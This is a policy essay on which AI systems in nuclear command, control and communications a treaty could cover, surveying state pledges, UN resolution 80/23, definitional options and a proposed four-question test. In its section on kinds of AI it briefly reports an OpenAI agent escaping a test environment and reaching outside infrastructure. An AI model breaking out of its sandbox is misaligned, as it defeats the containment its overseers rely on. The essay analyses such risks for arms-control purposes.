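# Which AI Systems Count as Nuclear: Classifying Warning, Intelligence, Targeting, Communications and Decision-Support Uses for a Treaty

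## How nuclear command works and what states have promised about AI

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, facilities and networks through which a country's leaders learn of an attack, decide how to respond and direct their nuclear forces. Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Militaries are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to the sensors, intelligence offices and planning staffs that inform nuclear decisions, and some of that AI may become part of NC3.

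The Arms Control Association's factsheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, reports that all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have committed themselves to some form of human control over nuclear weapons, and that India and Pakistan have made similar statements. But no text that states have adopted identifies the AI systems these commitments cover. The association found no agreed definitions, constraints or guidelines for AI tools in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on putting the principle into practice. A model that flags a missile launch, a program that translates intercepted messages and a tool that schedules submarine repairs could all be covered or all be excluded, depending on how the commitments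 are interpreted.

A treaty that banned some of these uses of AI would have to distinguish them from the uses it allowed. No such treaty exists, and anyone drafting one would have to start with the steps between a sensor reading and an order.

### From sensor to order

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes nuclear use as the end of a long process that runs through many interdependent systems, though people often picture it as a single decision by one leader. Shanahan is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, and his account follows American doctrine.

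In a missile attack on the United States, satellites pick up the heat of the rocket exhausts, and radars track the missiles once they rise into view. Crews at warning centres judge whether the data show a real attack, how large it is and where it is heading. Senior officers pass that judgement to the president and set out options, most of which planners prepared long before. The president chooses one or decides to wait. Military staff turn a decision to strike into a coded order, and the crews of submarines, missile silos and bombers check that the order is genuine before they carry it out. In a slower crisis, leaders may have days or weeks to decide, and intelligence reports and staff papers then shape the decision more than radar tracks do.

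In US doctrine, nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's exercise of authority and direction over nuclear operations through established lines of command. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the means of exercising it. The distinction matters because a promise about AI can apply to either one. A president can keep full legal authority even when software has selected, ranked and summarised everything on his screen.

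The doctrine divides NC2 into five broad functions. The right-hand column of the table breaks these into the narrower jobs, or nuclear functions, that a treaty would have to classify.

| Function in US doctrine | What it covers | Nuclear functions within it |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces and weapons | Readiness and logistics |
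| Planning | Developing and changing plans for the use of nuclear weapons | Targeting |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets, emerging nuclear powers and world events | Warning; intelligence |
| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation on the use of nuclear weapons | Decision support |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to execute or terminate a strike, or to destroy or disable weapons | Communications and execution |

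The boundary of NC3 is much less clear in practice than in the table. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and Shanahan adds that a "staggering" number of networks, sensors and platforms outside NC3 feed into it or could do so. For example, a conventional surveillance drone is not an NC3 system, but its pictures may reach an analyst trying to work out whether an enemy has moved its missiles. In some other nuclear-armed states, the boundary is even harder to find.

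Writing in September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures, though he thought AI was all but certain to enter neighbouring systems. He also quotes testimony that seems to conflict with the first of these judgements. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", with the AI subordinate to human authority. The two statements are compatible if Cotton's "decision-making" means staff work and not the president's own deliberation. An outsider can't tell which he meant, and a treaty would have to remove this kind of ambiguity.

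### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an incoming attack but before the warheads land. A leader might do this because missiles in silos sit at fixed locations the enemy knows, and they could be destroyed while the leader waits for proof. Missiles on submarines don't create the same pressure to launch early, as long as the enemy cannot find them.

A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can take much less. Detection and assessment take up the first part of that time, and transmitting the order and launching the missiles take up the last. In some scenarios, according to Shanahan, this leaves the leader "mere minutes" to decide whether to launch ballistic missiles, which nobody can recall in flight.

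AI could lengthen or shorten this interval. Software that sorts sensor data faster than a human crew might give a leader a few more minutes to think, but it might also produce a confident wrong answer when people are least able to check it. People tend to accept a machine's output over their own judgement or other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. Shanahan expects time pressure, ambiguity and stress to make this tendency worse. Warning systems raised false alarms long before modern AI, and people need time to question them. If every state's staff can produce an assessment in one minute instead of five, leaders may also come to feel that they have to decide faster.

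De-alerting, which means keeping weapons in a condition that takes longer to launch from, gives leaders more time to decide without any change to software. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) recommends it for that reason, alongside reliable hotlines. Where states keep forces ready to launch on warning, the danger of an AI error depends largely on how much time there is to check for it. A planning staff that reviews a target list over several months has a fair chance of catching a mistake, but a warning crew has very little chance of catching the same sort of mistake in an assessment due in two minutes.

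### Kinds of AI

The word "AI" covers systems that fail in different ways. Rule-based automation follows instructions written by programmers, such as "if two independent sensors report a launch, sound the alarm", so an engineer can read the rule and predict what it will do. A machine-learning model instead learns statistical patterns from examples. It may pick out a missile plume better than any written rule, but nobody can list its rules, and it may go wrong on data unlike the examples. Large language models are machine-learning models trained on very large amounts of text. They can summarise, translate, write code and draft plans, but they sometimes produce fluent statements that are false. AI agents, usually built around a language model, carry out a series of actions across software and networks with little or no supervision. Shanahan expects that enforcing prohibitions on an agent will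 be far harder than directing it to a task. The European Leadership Network points to a recent breach in which an OpenAI agent got out of a test environment and reached outside infrastructure, but cautions that this does not show that a language model could penetrate nuclear command systems.

A treaty's definition of "AI" would therefore matter a good deal. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses the term in its broadest sense, for techniques that let computers solve problems that once required human thought. A definition that wide could cover some rule-based systems that militaries have run for decades. A narrower one, limited to machine learning, would exclude those systems but would also give states a reason to argue about whether a particular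 system uses machine learning.

### The promises in order

In August 2022 Britain, France and the United States made the earliest commitment that diplomats now cite in this debate. They submitted a working paper to that year's NPT Review Conference, the periodic meeting at which the treaty's members review its implementation. The commitment does not mention AI, but it promises that people will stay in control of, and involved in, every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. Read literally, "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the intelligence report and the warning display. But the promise covers only "critical" actions, and the paper does not specify which actions are critical.

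Britain had mentioned AI two months earlier in its defence AI strategy, but made a looser promise to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI in its strategic systems. The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 kept the language of informing and executing. It extended the promise to decisions to end nuclear use as well as to start it, and referred to a human "in the loop".

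The Arms Control Association traces the definition of a human "in the loop" to the US Department of Defense, which in 2012 applied the phrase to weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. (A person "on the loop" can only step in to stop the machine.) This definition makes sense for firing a weapon but is much harder to apply to handling information. An analyst who reads a machine-written summary and forwards it is in the loop in one sense, but may have no way of knowing what the summary left out.

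An early draft of the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy included a sentence nearly identical to the 2022 wording, as Shanahan recounts, but the final version contains no reference to nuclear weapons. The sentence reappeared in the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, and the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed that document.

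The next promise is the best known, but it is narrower. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This brought in China and linked AI to nuclear use in a statement by two rivals, but it covers only the decision itself. If a model wrongly convinced a president that an attack was under way and he ordered a launch, a human would still have made the decision, and on a literal reading both countries would have kept their word. The European Leadership Network calls the statement an encouraging precedent that did not define how the commitment should work in practice. It says decision-makers must at least know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

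In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution" of the president's nuclear decisions. That wording applies to the step after the decision. Of the three texts, only the 2022 one covers the information that comes before it.

Other governments have described human control in different terms. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 calls for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to stay under human control. Pakistan supports the principle of "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Russia, in a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, called human control an important constraint on weapons with AI. But it opposed writing "meaningful human control" and several similar phrases into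 international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. The Arms Control Association's factsheet has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

Russia's complaint about definitions is fair, even though Russia has an interest in keeping its obligations vague. States have argued for more than ten years about human control over autonomous weapons, which can find, select and attack targets without human intervention once switched on. Bruun and colleagues report that some governments want "meaningful human control", which implies that a person constantly makes analytical decisions, while others think the necessary involvement depends on the context. In 2025 most states became more receptive to a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". They still disagreed on whether international humanitarian law already requires such control, and India and Israel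 were among those with reservations about the phrase. Even full agreement in those talks would not settle the nuclear question, because the talks cover weapons that attack targets, not warning displays or briefing notes. From here on, "human control" means people's actual ability to understand, question, refuse and stop what a system does.

### Resolution 80/23

The United Nations General Assembly came closest to setting a rule for all states on 1 December 2025, when it adopted resolution 80/23. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico proposed the text in October, according to the United Nations' entry for the draft resolution (2025). The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on 6 November by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, and the full Assembly adopted it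 by 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded human control and oversight over the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", rather than over a decision or an action. The demand includes systems that integrate AI and applies until states have eliminated the weapons. The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this control, put it into operation and ensure that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asked them to tell relevant forums, voluntarily, how they were doing so. The preamble is more technically detailed than any of the earlier promises, with concerns about shortened response times, hallucinations, intrusion and automation bias.

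The resolution is useful to a treaty drafter because it covers nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems as well as the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it does not define human control and oversight, or list the systems that make up NC3. It is therefore unclear whether the demand applies to a satellite analysis tool that sits outside a state's formal NC3 but still shapes what its leaders believe. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are also recommendations, even when they use the word "demands".

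The vote was a weak basis for a norm among the states that matter most. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that no nuclear-weapon state voted in favour. China must therefore have abstained. On the same day the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and neither Britain nor France opposed it or abstained, so a general dislike of UN texts on military AI does not explain the result. Both governments opposed the nuclear text even though its preamble takes note of their own promise about "informing and executing".

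The Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda for its next session, which opened in September 2026. In that session's disarmament debate, on 19 October, the Indian delegate Manish Tewari said that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions" and that the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans" (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). India's position therefore covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the Biden-Xi statement does, and not the whole command and control system.

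### Promises made in 2026

The NPT's review conference in the spring of 2026 ended without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). Several nuclear-weapon states had set out their positions in national reports beforehand. The Trump administration said it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The American promise thus still covered "informing" after a change of president. Russia's report gave human involvement and judgement "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the top military and political leadership. France referred to the 2022 working paper.

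A call for a treaty came from outside government. On 16 July 2026 a Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, with more than 200 participants including scientists, policymakers and religious leaders, adopted the Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace, which binds no state. Its signatories want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. They also want longer decision times and fail-safe reviews of nuclear forces. "Reckless" would be a poor term for a treaty because no government will describe its own integration that way. The European Leadership Network thinks the treaty deserves serious consideration, but it expects negotiations to take time and wants voluntary exchanges between governments to start in parallel.

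After Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the two governments issued separate accounts. War on the Rocks (2026) quotes both. The Chinese readout affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The American readout announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for SI incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. None of the quoted passages mentions nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks interprets the Chinese sentence as echoing the 2024 statement, which is plausible, but a promise about all AI gives even less guidance on a particular warning system than a promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons. The arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification, and War on the Rocks classes them as confidence-building measures, not arms control.

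Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The fullest American account comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's interview with CNBC the next day. Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two presidents had agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and had ruled out autonomous SI "for major military actions". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both accounts.

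Bessent's sentence would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but it is also the weakest of the American formulations. "Involved" is a weaker requirement than "control", "major" is undefined, and the grammar suggests the AI makes the decision, with humans only taking part. The grammar of a television interview shouldn't be given too much weight, but neither government had explained how the understanding would work when Udinmwen (2026) wrote about it on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that details of the incident channel were also still open on the day of the meeting, and that Trump used his summit speech to oppose any "globalist" regulation of AI. That opposition makes a binding treaty with American participation look remote for now, though it need not rule out a narrow bilateral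 agreement on nuclear uses.

On 4 December 2026, at the end of their first review conference, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons also called for human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The parties warned about AI in nuclear command, control, communication "and early warning systems", according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Neither the Biden-Xi statement nor resolution 80/23 names early warning, the function in which a machine's error would leave people the least time to object.

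## Ways to decide which AI systems a treaty covers

The promises made so far range in scope from a single decision to whole command systems. A treaty would need a rule for classifying actual software, including software that negotiators did not consider. States have made little progress towards one. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found broad agreement on human control of nuclear decisions but no clear definition of the actions that must stay under it.

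### Five places to draw the line

Under the simplest rule, negotiators could list the NC3 systems on each side and ban AI from all of them. Inspectors would know what to look for, but the list would be long and largely secret. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, cites an estimate of more than 200 systems in the US architecture. Most NC3 systems also serve conventional missions. A list would wrongly cover a program that plans office cleaning at a listed command centre, and it would miss the image-recognition software on a conventional drone whose pictures inform nuclear judgements.

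A rule based on function classifies a system by the job its output does, such as missile warning, whatever the system is called and whoever owns it. This rule would cover the drone, but also harmless systems used within the function, such as a simulator that generates fictional attacks to train warning crews. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) suggests that AI could be useful for training, because a model's tendency to make things up produces scenarios that crews would not expect. A functional rule can also miss a system that nobody assigned a nuclear function. For example, a defence ministry might buy a general-purpose model, one that can perform many tasks, for office work, and a staff officer might then use it to summarise foreign broadcasts in a crisis.

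Saltini also wants a "firm line" between rule-based AI, basic machine learning and deep learning, which uses many layers of artificial neurons, because their risks are very different. That is sensible advice for engineers, but technique is a poor way to decide which systems a treaty covers. A ban on deep learning would cover a model that predicts when a submarine's pumps will wear out, but not Oko, the partly automated Soviet warning system that falsely reported an incoming American missile attack in 1983.

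Experts don't agree on which techniques count as AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a 2023 study by the research organisation CNA for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues include "classic AI" that now looks rudimentary. By that definition, the United States already uses AI to combine data from several sensors for missile warning. Mennesson and Harjani, writing for the Singapore institute RSIS, reserve the term in the context of nuclear command, control and communications for systems trained on large datasets, which would probably exclude the missile-warning software.

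A treaty could also sort systems by how much control people have over them and ban those that act alone. This would ban software that reroutes a message around a damaged relay in a fraction of a second, which Saltini, Mishra and Reiner point out no human could do at that speed. But it would allow a program that recommends a response and waits for an officer to press "accept", even if the officer has only ninety seconds and no other source of information.

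A treaty could ban any AI whose mistakes might contribute to nuclear use. This test comes closest to what people fear, but it would cover a program that calculates blast damage for a war plan, even though planners could find any mistake by recalculating the figures another way over several months. It would also miss a submarine-tracking model that is dangerous because it is accurate. A state that believes its submarines have become easy to find may decide to launch its missiles on warning, a reaction Su and colleagues consider possible when AI threatens a state's ability to strike back.

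Each rule fails because the risk depends on several factors. Saltini names the model's characteristics, where a state installs it, and the level of human control and backup around it. A workable rule would have to combine a system's function, its consequences, and people's real ability to catch its mistakes. It could largely ignore the AI technique, except as evidence of how a system is likely to fail.

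### What counts as a nuclear function

A rule that starts with a system's function needs a list of functions, and the published lists differ. US doctrine lists five, from force management to force direction. The IST primer concentrates on three areas (strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting), which were chosen for a workshop exercise. CNA lists eight and deliberately limits them to what a state does to manage nuclear forces it has already deployed.

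| Nuclear function | US doctrine | Saltini and colleagues (IST) | McDonnell and colleagues (CNA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Situation monitoring | Strategic warning | Early warning and attack characterisation |
| Intelligence | Situation monitoring | Feeds all three areas | Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; battle damage assessment |
| Decision support | Decision-making | Decision support | Leadership decision-making, command and control |
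| Targeting | Planning | Adaptive targeting | Targeting; employment planning |
| Communications and execution | Force direction | Treated under decision support | Communications; command and control |
| Readiness and logistics | Force management | No separate area | No separate function |
| Missile defence | No separate function | No separate area | Active air and missile defence |

The choice of scheme would affect which systems a treaty covers. A treaty that copied CNA's eight functions would cover software that assigns interceptors to incoming missiles, but would have no obvious place for a model that selects which submarine goes to sea next. A treaty built on US doctrine would do the reverse. Both omissions were reasonable in their original settings, because CNA was studying operations and the Pentagon was describing its own organisation. A treaty has a different purpose, and it should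 cover readiness at least far enough that the systems involved are tested.

The categories also overlap. Saltini and colleagues describe warning, decision support and targeting as a continuous cycle in which a detected launch feeds into the assessment, which then changes the priority of targets. One model could serve all three functions, and an error in warning could carry over into the other two. A treaty should therefore use functions to decide whether it covers a system, without trying to assign each system to exactly one function.

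Basing a treaty on the term "NC3" would be risky because China and the United States use it differently. Su and colleagues report that in China it refers primarily to the software and applications used in technical systems for command and control. In US doctrine, it includes the infrastructure behind all five NC3 functions. If both countries signed a ban on AI "in NC3", the United States would have accepted limits on its sensors and planning tools, while China could argue in good faith that the treaty did not cover its own. However, the SIPRI paper finds that every state designs its architecture to give leaders timely warning of an attack and to let them carry out nuclear plans. Negotiators could start from those two purposes and leave out the acronym.

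### A narrow ban or a broad one

Governments also disagree about how much of the process leading to a launch order a treaty should cover. Some would ban only AI that makes the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others would also cover AI that informs it.

The United States and China used the narrow formula in their 2024 statement, and India uses it in its own policy. Britain, France and the United States have used the broad one since 2022. The United States has used both because the 2024 statement had to be wording that Beijing would also accept. Resolution 80/23 contains both versions. Egypt went further than either when it explained its vote, referring to AI risks across the "entire lifecycle" of nuclear weapons.

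Britain, France and the United States have promised to keep humans involved in informing nuclear decisions, but they have never promised to keep AI out of that process. No nuclear-armed state has proposed banning the AI that informs its leaders, and the larger ones seem keen to use it. In a comparison reprinted in *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (Observer Research Foundation, India, 2026), Saltini found that American, Chinese and Russian writing presents AI as useful for early warning, command and targeting. Some Russian sources also mention planning for retaliation.

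States might sign the narrow ban because it would prohibit something no government admits to wanting, so they would give up little. The ban might still matter if a frightened government later considered letting a machine decide whether to launch. But it would not address the more likely failure, in which a person orders a launch because software misinformed them.

The broad ban addresses that failure, but it would also remove some AI that could make nuclear war less likely. Better processing of sensor data, for example, might reduce false alarms, a benefit ORF lists. McDonnell and colleagues found that AI could raise nuclear risk in some ways and lower it in others, such as by giving leaders more time to decide. They could not conclude which effects would prevail, and thought it would depend on what each country did and how. This counts against both banning every use that informs a decision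 and leaving all of them alone. The more promising course is to consider every use the broad ban covers, but ban only those whose mistakes people could not catch or reverse.

### What governments said about resolution 80/23

The explanations of vote on resolution 80/23 show which objections better drafting could meet. In their joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), the only reason France, the United Kingdom and the United States gave for opposing the resolution was that it did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. They then repeated their commitment on informing and executing decisions. France delivered the statement after the vote, on 31 October, so the committee must have voted by then, not on 6 November as the Arms Control Association reports.

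Their complaint has some basis. The UN General Assembly mentioned opportunities in the preamble, but only for disarmament, for verifying it, and for reducing risk in support of it. There is no mention that AI might make a warning system more reliable. Japan abstained for a similar reason, wanting a better balance between risks and opportunities.

India objected to the wording and abstained. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), a speech-recognition transcript, the Indian delegate said that the subject needed more deliberation, including on concepts that states understand or interpret differently. He added that AI could improve NC3 and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.

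Switzerland voted for the text but criticised its drafting, and this criticism is hard to dismiss as the self-interest of a nuclear power. Its delegate said the text did not address what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons or set out the follow-up work in concrete terms. Switzerland abstained on a preambular paragraph about technical failures because the paragraph seemed to mix general digital risks, such as intrusion, with weaknesses specific to AI. It also thought the paragraph might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

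Mennesson and Harjani, writing for RSIS, summarise three other positions. Russia thought it premature for the General Assembly to take up the matter before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. China reasoned much as the other nuclear-weapon states did. Pakistan argued that the resolution left out risks beyond NC3 and did not account for how much states differ in how they manage these systems and what they disclose about them.

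Supporters of the text answered some of this in their own explanations. Egypt regretted that Mexico, which led the drafting, had given up much of the text's ambition in search of agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states still refused to support it. Zimbabwe (2025) read the resolution as an unequivocal demand for "total and uncompromised human control" and rejected the word "possible" in the title, arguing that the risks are real. Neither country answered India's point about definitions, and "total" control is no easier to apply to a particular program than "human control and oversight".

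A more precise text might satisfy India and Switzerland. A fuller account of benefits would remove the three Western powers' stated objection but might not change their votes. The United States also opposed the companion resolution on military AI, which it feared could lead to a global regime of centralised control over the technology. No definition would meet that objection, or Russia's objection to the forum.

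### What other legal texts offer

Of the laws that have dealt with similar boundary problems, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the closest wording. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it places no duty on a nuclear force, but treaty drafters could use its wording as a model.

The Act lists uses that it treats as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Article 6(3) then releases a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". At least one of four conditions must apply:

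- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people stays high-risk whatever the conditions say.

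Material influence is the right idea for a nuclear treaty, but these exemptions would be dangerous in one because almost everything before a president's decision is preparatory. The Act's recitals give the translation of documents as an example of a preparatory task, which is reasonable when a recruiter can check the original application next week. If a model mistranslates an intercepted order during a crisis and makes an exercise look like an attack, nobody may have time to check the original. A nuclear treaty would need exemptions that depend on the chance to correct the output rather than on how modest the task sounds. The rule on profiling is more useful, since drafters could copy it to exclude certain uses from any exemption.

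The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, defines chemical weapons by purpose. Under its general-purpose criterion, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds types and quantities consistent with that purpose. The Convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, guide declarations and inspections but do not limit the ban. For example, chlorine is not on any schedule because industry uses so much of it, but a chlorine bomb is still a chemical weapon.

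This combination of a general rule and a list for inspectors suits AI well. The rule would cover a general-purpose model as soon as someone put it to a prohibited use, and the list could change without changing the ban. Several tonnes of a nerve agent are evidence of intent, but AI has no equivalent of quantity, and a copy of a language model looks the same in a press office as in a warning centre. The nearest substitute would be the model's connections: which data it receives, who sees its output, and what that person can order.

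The United States and the Soviet Union tried a third method in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against long-range missiles. The treaty covered interceptors, launchers and radars built and deployed for an ABM role, and also those of a type "tested in an ABM mode". A state could not escape the limits by calling an interceptor an air-defence missile if it had tested that type against targets that flew like long-range missiles. The other side could observe many such tests from a distance.

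The treaty did not define the phrase, and the two sides spent years arguing over what it covered. In 1997 Washington and Moscow agreed on speed limits for one class of shorter-range defences, of 3 kilometres per second for interceptors and 5 for test targets. That agreement never entered into force, and the United States left the treaty in 2002. An AI treaty might similarly cover any model that a state has used in a nuclear command exercise. But outsiders can't watch a command exercise as they can a missile test. Worse, a state could avoid the rule by never using its model in an exercise, and might then put an untested system into service.

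Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 protects certain results. It sets the policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, whether through the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, or the human actions needed to execute a president's decision. An engineer could work with this because it identifies what must not fail. But it doesn't define "compromise", and all three safeguards apply late in the process, so a false warning could lead to a properly authenticated order while leaving all of them intact.

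### A four-question test

The following test is an illustration. No state has adopted it, and no existing treaty or expert proposal contains it. It starts with a system's function, then borrows the idea of influence from the AI Act and the focus on actual use from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

1. Does the output reach a nuclear function?
2. Could an error change the outcome, meaning a nuclear judgement, an alert level, a target or an order?
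3. Can people check the output independently in time?
4. Can they undo its effect?

The treaty would prohibit a use if the answers to questions 1 and 2 are yes and the answer to either question 3 or question 4 is no. Every other use connected with nuclear forces would be ancillary, and would face either controls matched to its remaining risk or no controls.

The program that calculates blast damage is ancillary. Its results affect targeting, and an error could change a target, but planners have months to recalculate the figures and can revise the plan before anyone carries it out. The program that gives an officer ninety seconds to accept a recommendation fails on question 3, so the treaty would prohibit it even though the officer nominally has control. The training simulator is ancillary as long as its simulated attacks cannot appear on a live display.

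The drone's image-recognition software could be ancillary or prohibited, depending on how it is used. If analysts have the original pictures and a day to study them, and commanders can reverse whatever they do as a result, the use is ancillary. If the same software sends alerts straight to a command post during a crisis, with no time to look at the pictures, the use is prohibited. The test therefore classifies uses, not products, and a use can move from one class to the other as events speed up. States would have to apply the test to the worst conditions in which they expect to use a system, and they shouldn't count a check that works only in peacetime.

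"Independently" also needs a strict definition. In the American warning system, as Saltini and colleagues describe it, an alert requires detection by at least two different and independent sensor systems. If a single model processes the satellite and radar data before anyone sees either, the crew is relying on one source even though there are two sensors. A second AI trained on the same data would be a weak check for the same reason. The person checking needs evidence that has not passed through the model being checked, and enough time to use it.

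Question 4 is hard to answer because undoing an effect also requires undoing the other side's reaction, which no state can guarantee. A commander can stand down an alert within hours, for example, but a rival may have seen it and raised its own.

A treaty should prohibit a use that fails either of the last two questions, though some will find this too strict. Even a good check isn't enough without reversibility, because people under pressure miss things and need a second chance to correct the mistake. If drafters prohibited only the uses that failed both questions, a state could defend a warning model that nobody had time to question by arguing that it could always cancel the resulting alert.

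The test concerns only errors, so the submarine-tracking model that frightens a rival by working well would pass if its owners could check and reverse its outputs. States would need a separate agreement for that danger. The word "could" also makes question 2 very easy to satisfy, since almost any error could conceivably change a nuclear outcome. To judge whether an influence is "material", negotiators would need some idea of its size.

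### Putting a number on influence

One way to express the influence of an output is to compare how likely people are to act when they receive it with how likely they are to act when they receive a different one:

I = |P(action | output A) − P(action | output B)|

P(action | output A) is the probability that people take a given action after receiving output A. The vertical bars around the difference mean that only its size matters. I ranges from 0, when the output has no effect on whether people take the action, to 1, when it completely determines whether they do.

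Suppose a model reports either "attack likely" or "no attack", and the action is raising the alert level. In this invented example, commanders raise the alert 30 per cent of the time after the first report and 2 per cent of the time after the second, so I = 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. If an error swaps one report for the other in 1 per cent of uses, the expected number of wrong actions is 0.01 × 0.28 = 0.0028 per use, or about one a year at one use a day. Wrong actions include failing to raise the alert when commanders otherwise would have.

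The comparison must hold everything except the output constant. In practice, commanders would act more often after "attack likely" partly because real attacks also show up on radar and in intelligence reports, so a simple count would attribute the effect of that other evidence to the model. The 0.30 already includes the commanders' doubts about the machine, so reducing the result again because a human is in the loop would count those doubts twice.

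This is why the value of I can only be estimated in exercises. There have been very few nuclear crises, and Su and colleagues note that this leaves too little historical data even to train AI systems properly. Nobody could ethically feed false warnings to a real command post to measure the response. In an exercise, organisers can give the same scenario to many teams, show half of them output A and half output B, and count how many act.

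But players know that no missiles are coming, and they may be bolder or more careful than they would be in a real crisis. Small differences are also hard to detect. With 50 teams on each side, an estimate of 0.28 would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.13, which is precise enough to show that the influence is substantial. If the true figures were 4 per cent and 2 per cent, however, organisers would need more than 1,000 teams on each side to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and no country has that many senior nuclear commanders.

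So exercises can identify the most influential systems but will usually miss the weak ones, whose effects can add up. A tool with an I of 0.01 and the same 1 per cent error rate produces 0.0001 wrong actions per use on average. Twenty-eight uses cause as much expected harm as one use of the warning model, and an intelligence staff might consult such a tool hundreds of times a day.

Tools that might look harmless when assessed one at a time can also have a large combined influence if their errors coincide. For example, ten offices might each produce a summary that can raise the chance of an alert by 0.03. If their errors are unrelated, most will occur at different times and other evidence may correct them. But if all ten offices use the same model and it misreads an event, a commander sees ten apparently separate reports that agree. Adding their effects gives a combined influence of 0.30,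 more than that of the warning model, and the real figure could be higher because agreement is persuasive. A treaty would have to measure the influence of systems that share a model or a data source as if they were a single system.

The formula does not supply a threshold. An I of 0.05 might be tolerable for sending another reconnaissance flight but far too high for launching a missile. Negotiators would have to set limits for each kind of action, though for launch they would probably do better to ban the use outright.

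## Early warning of missile attack

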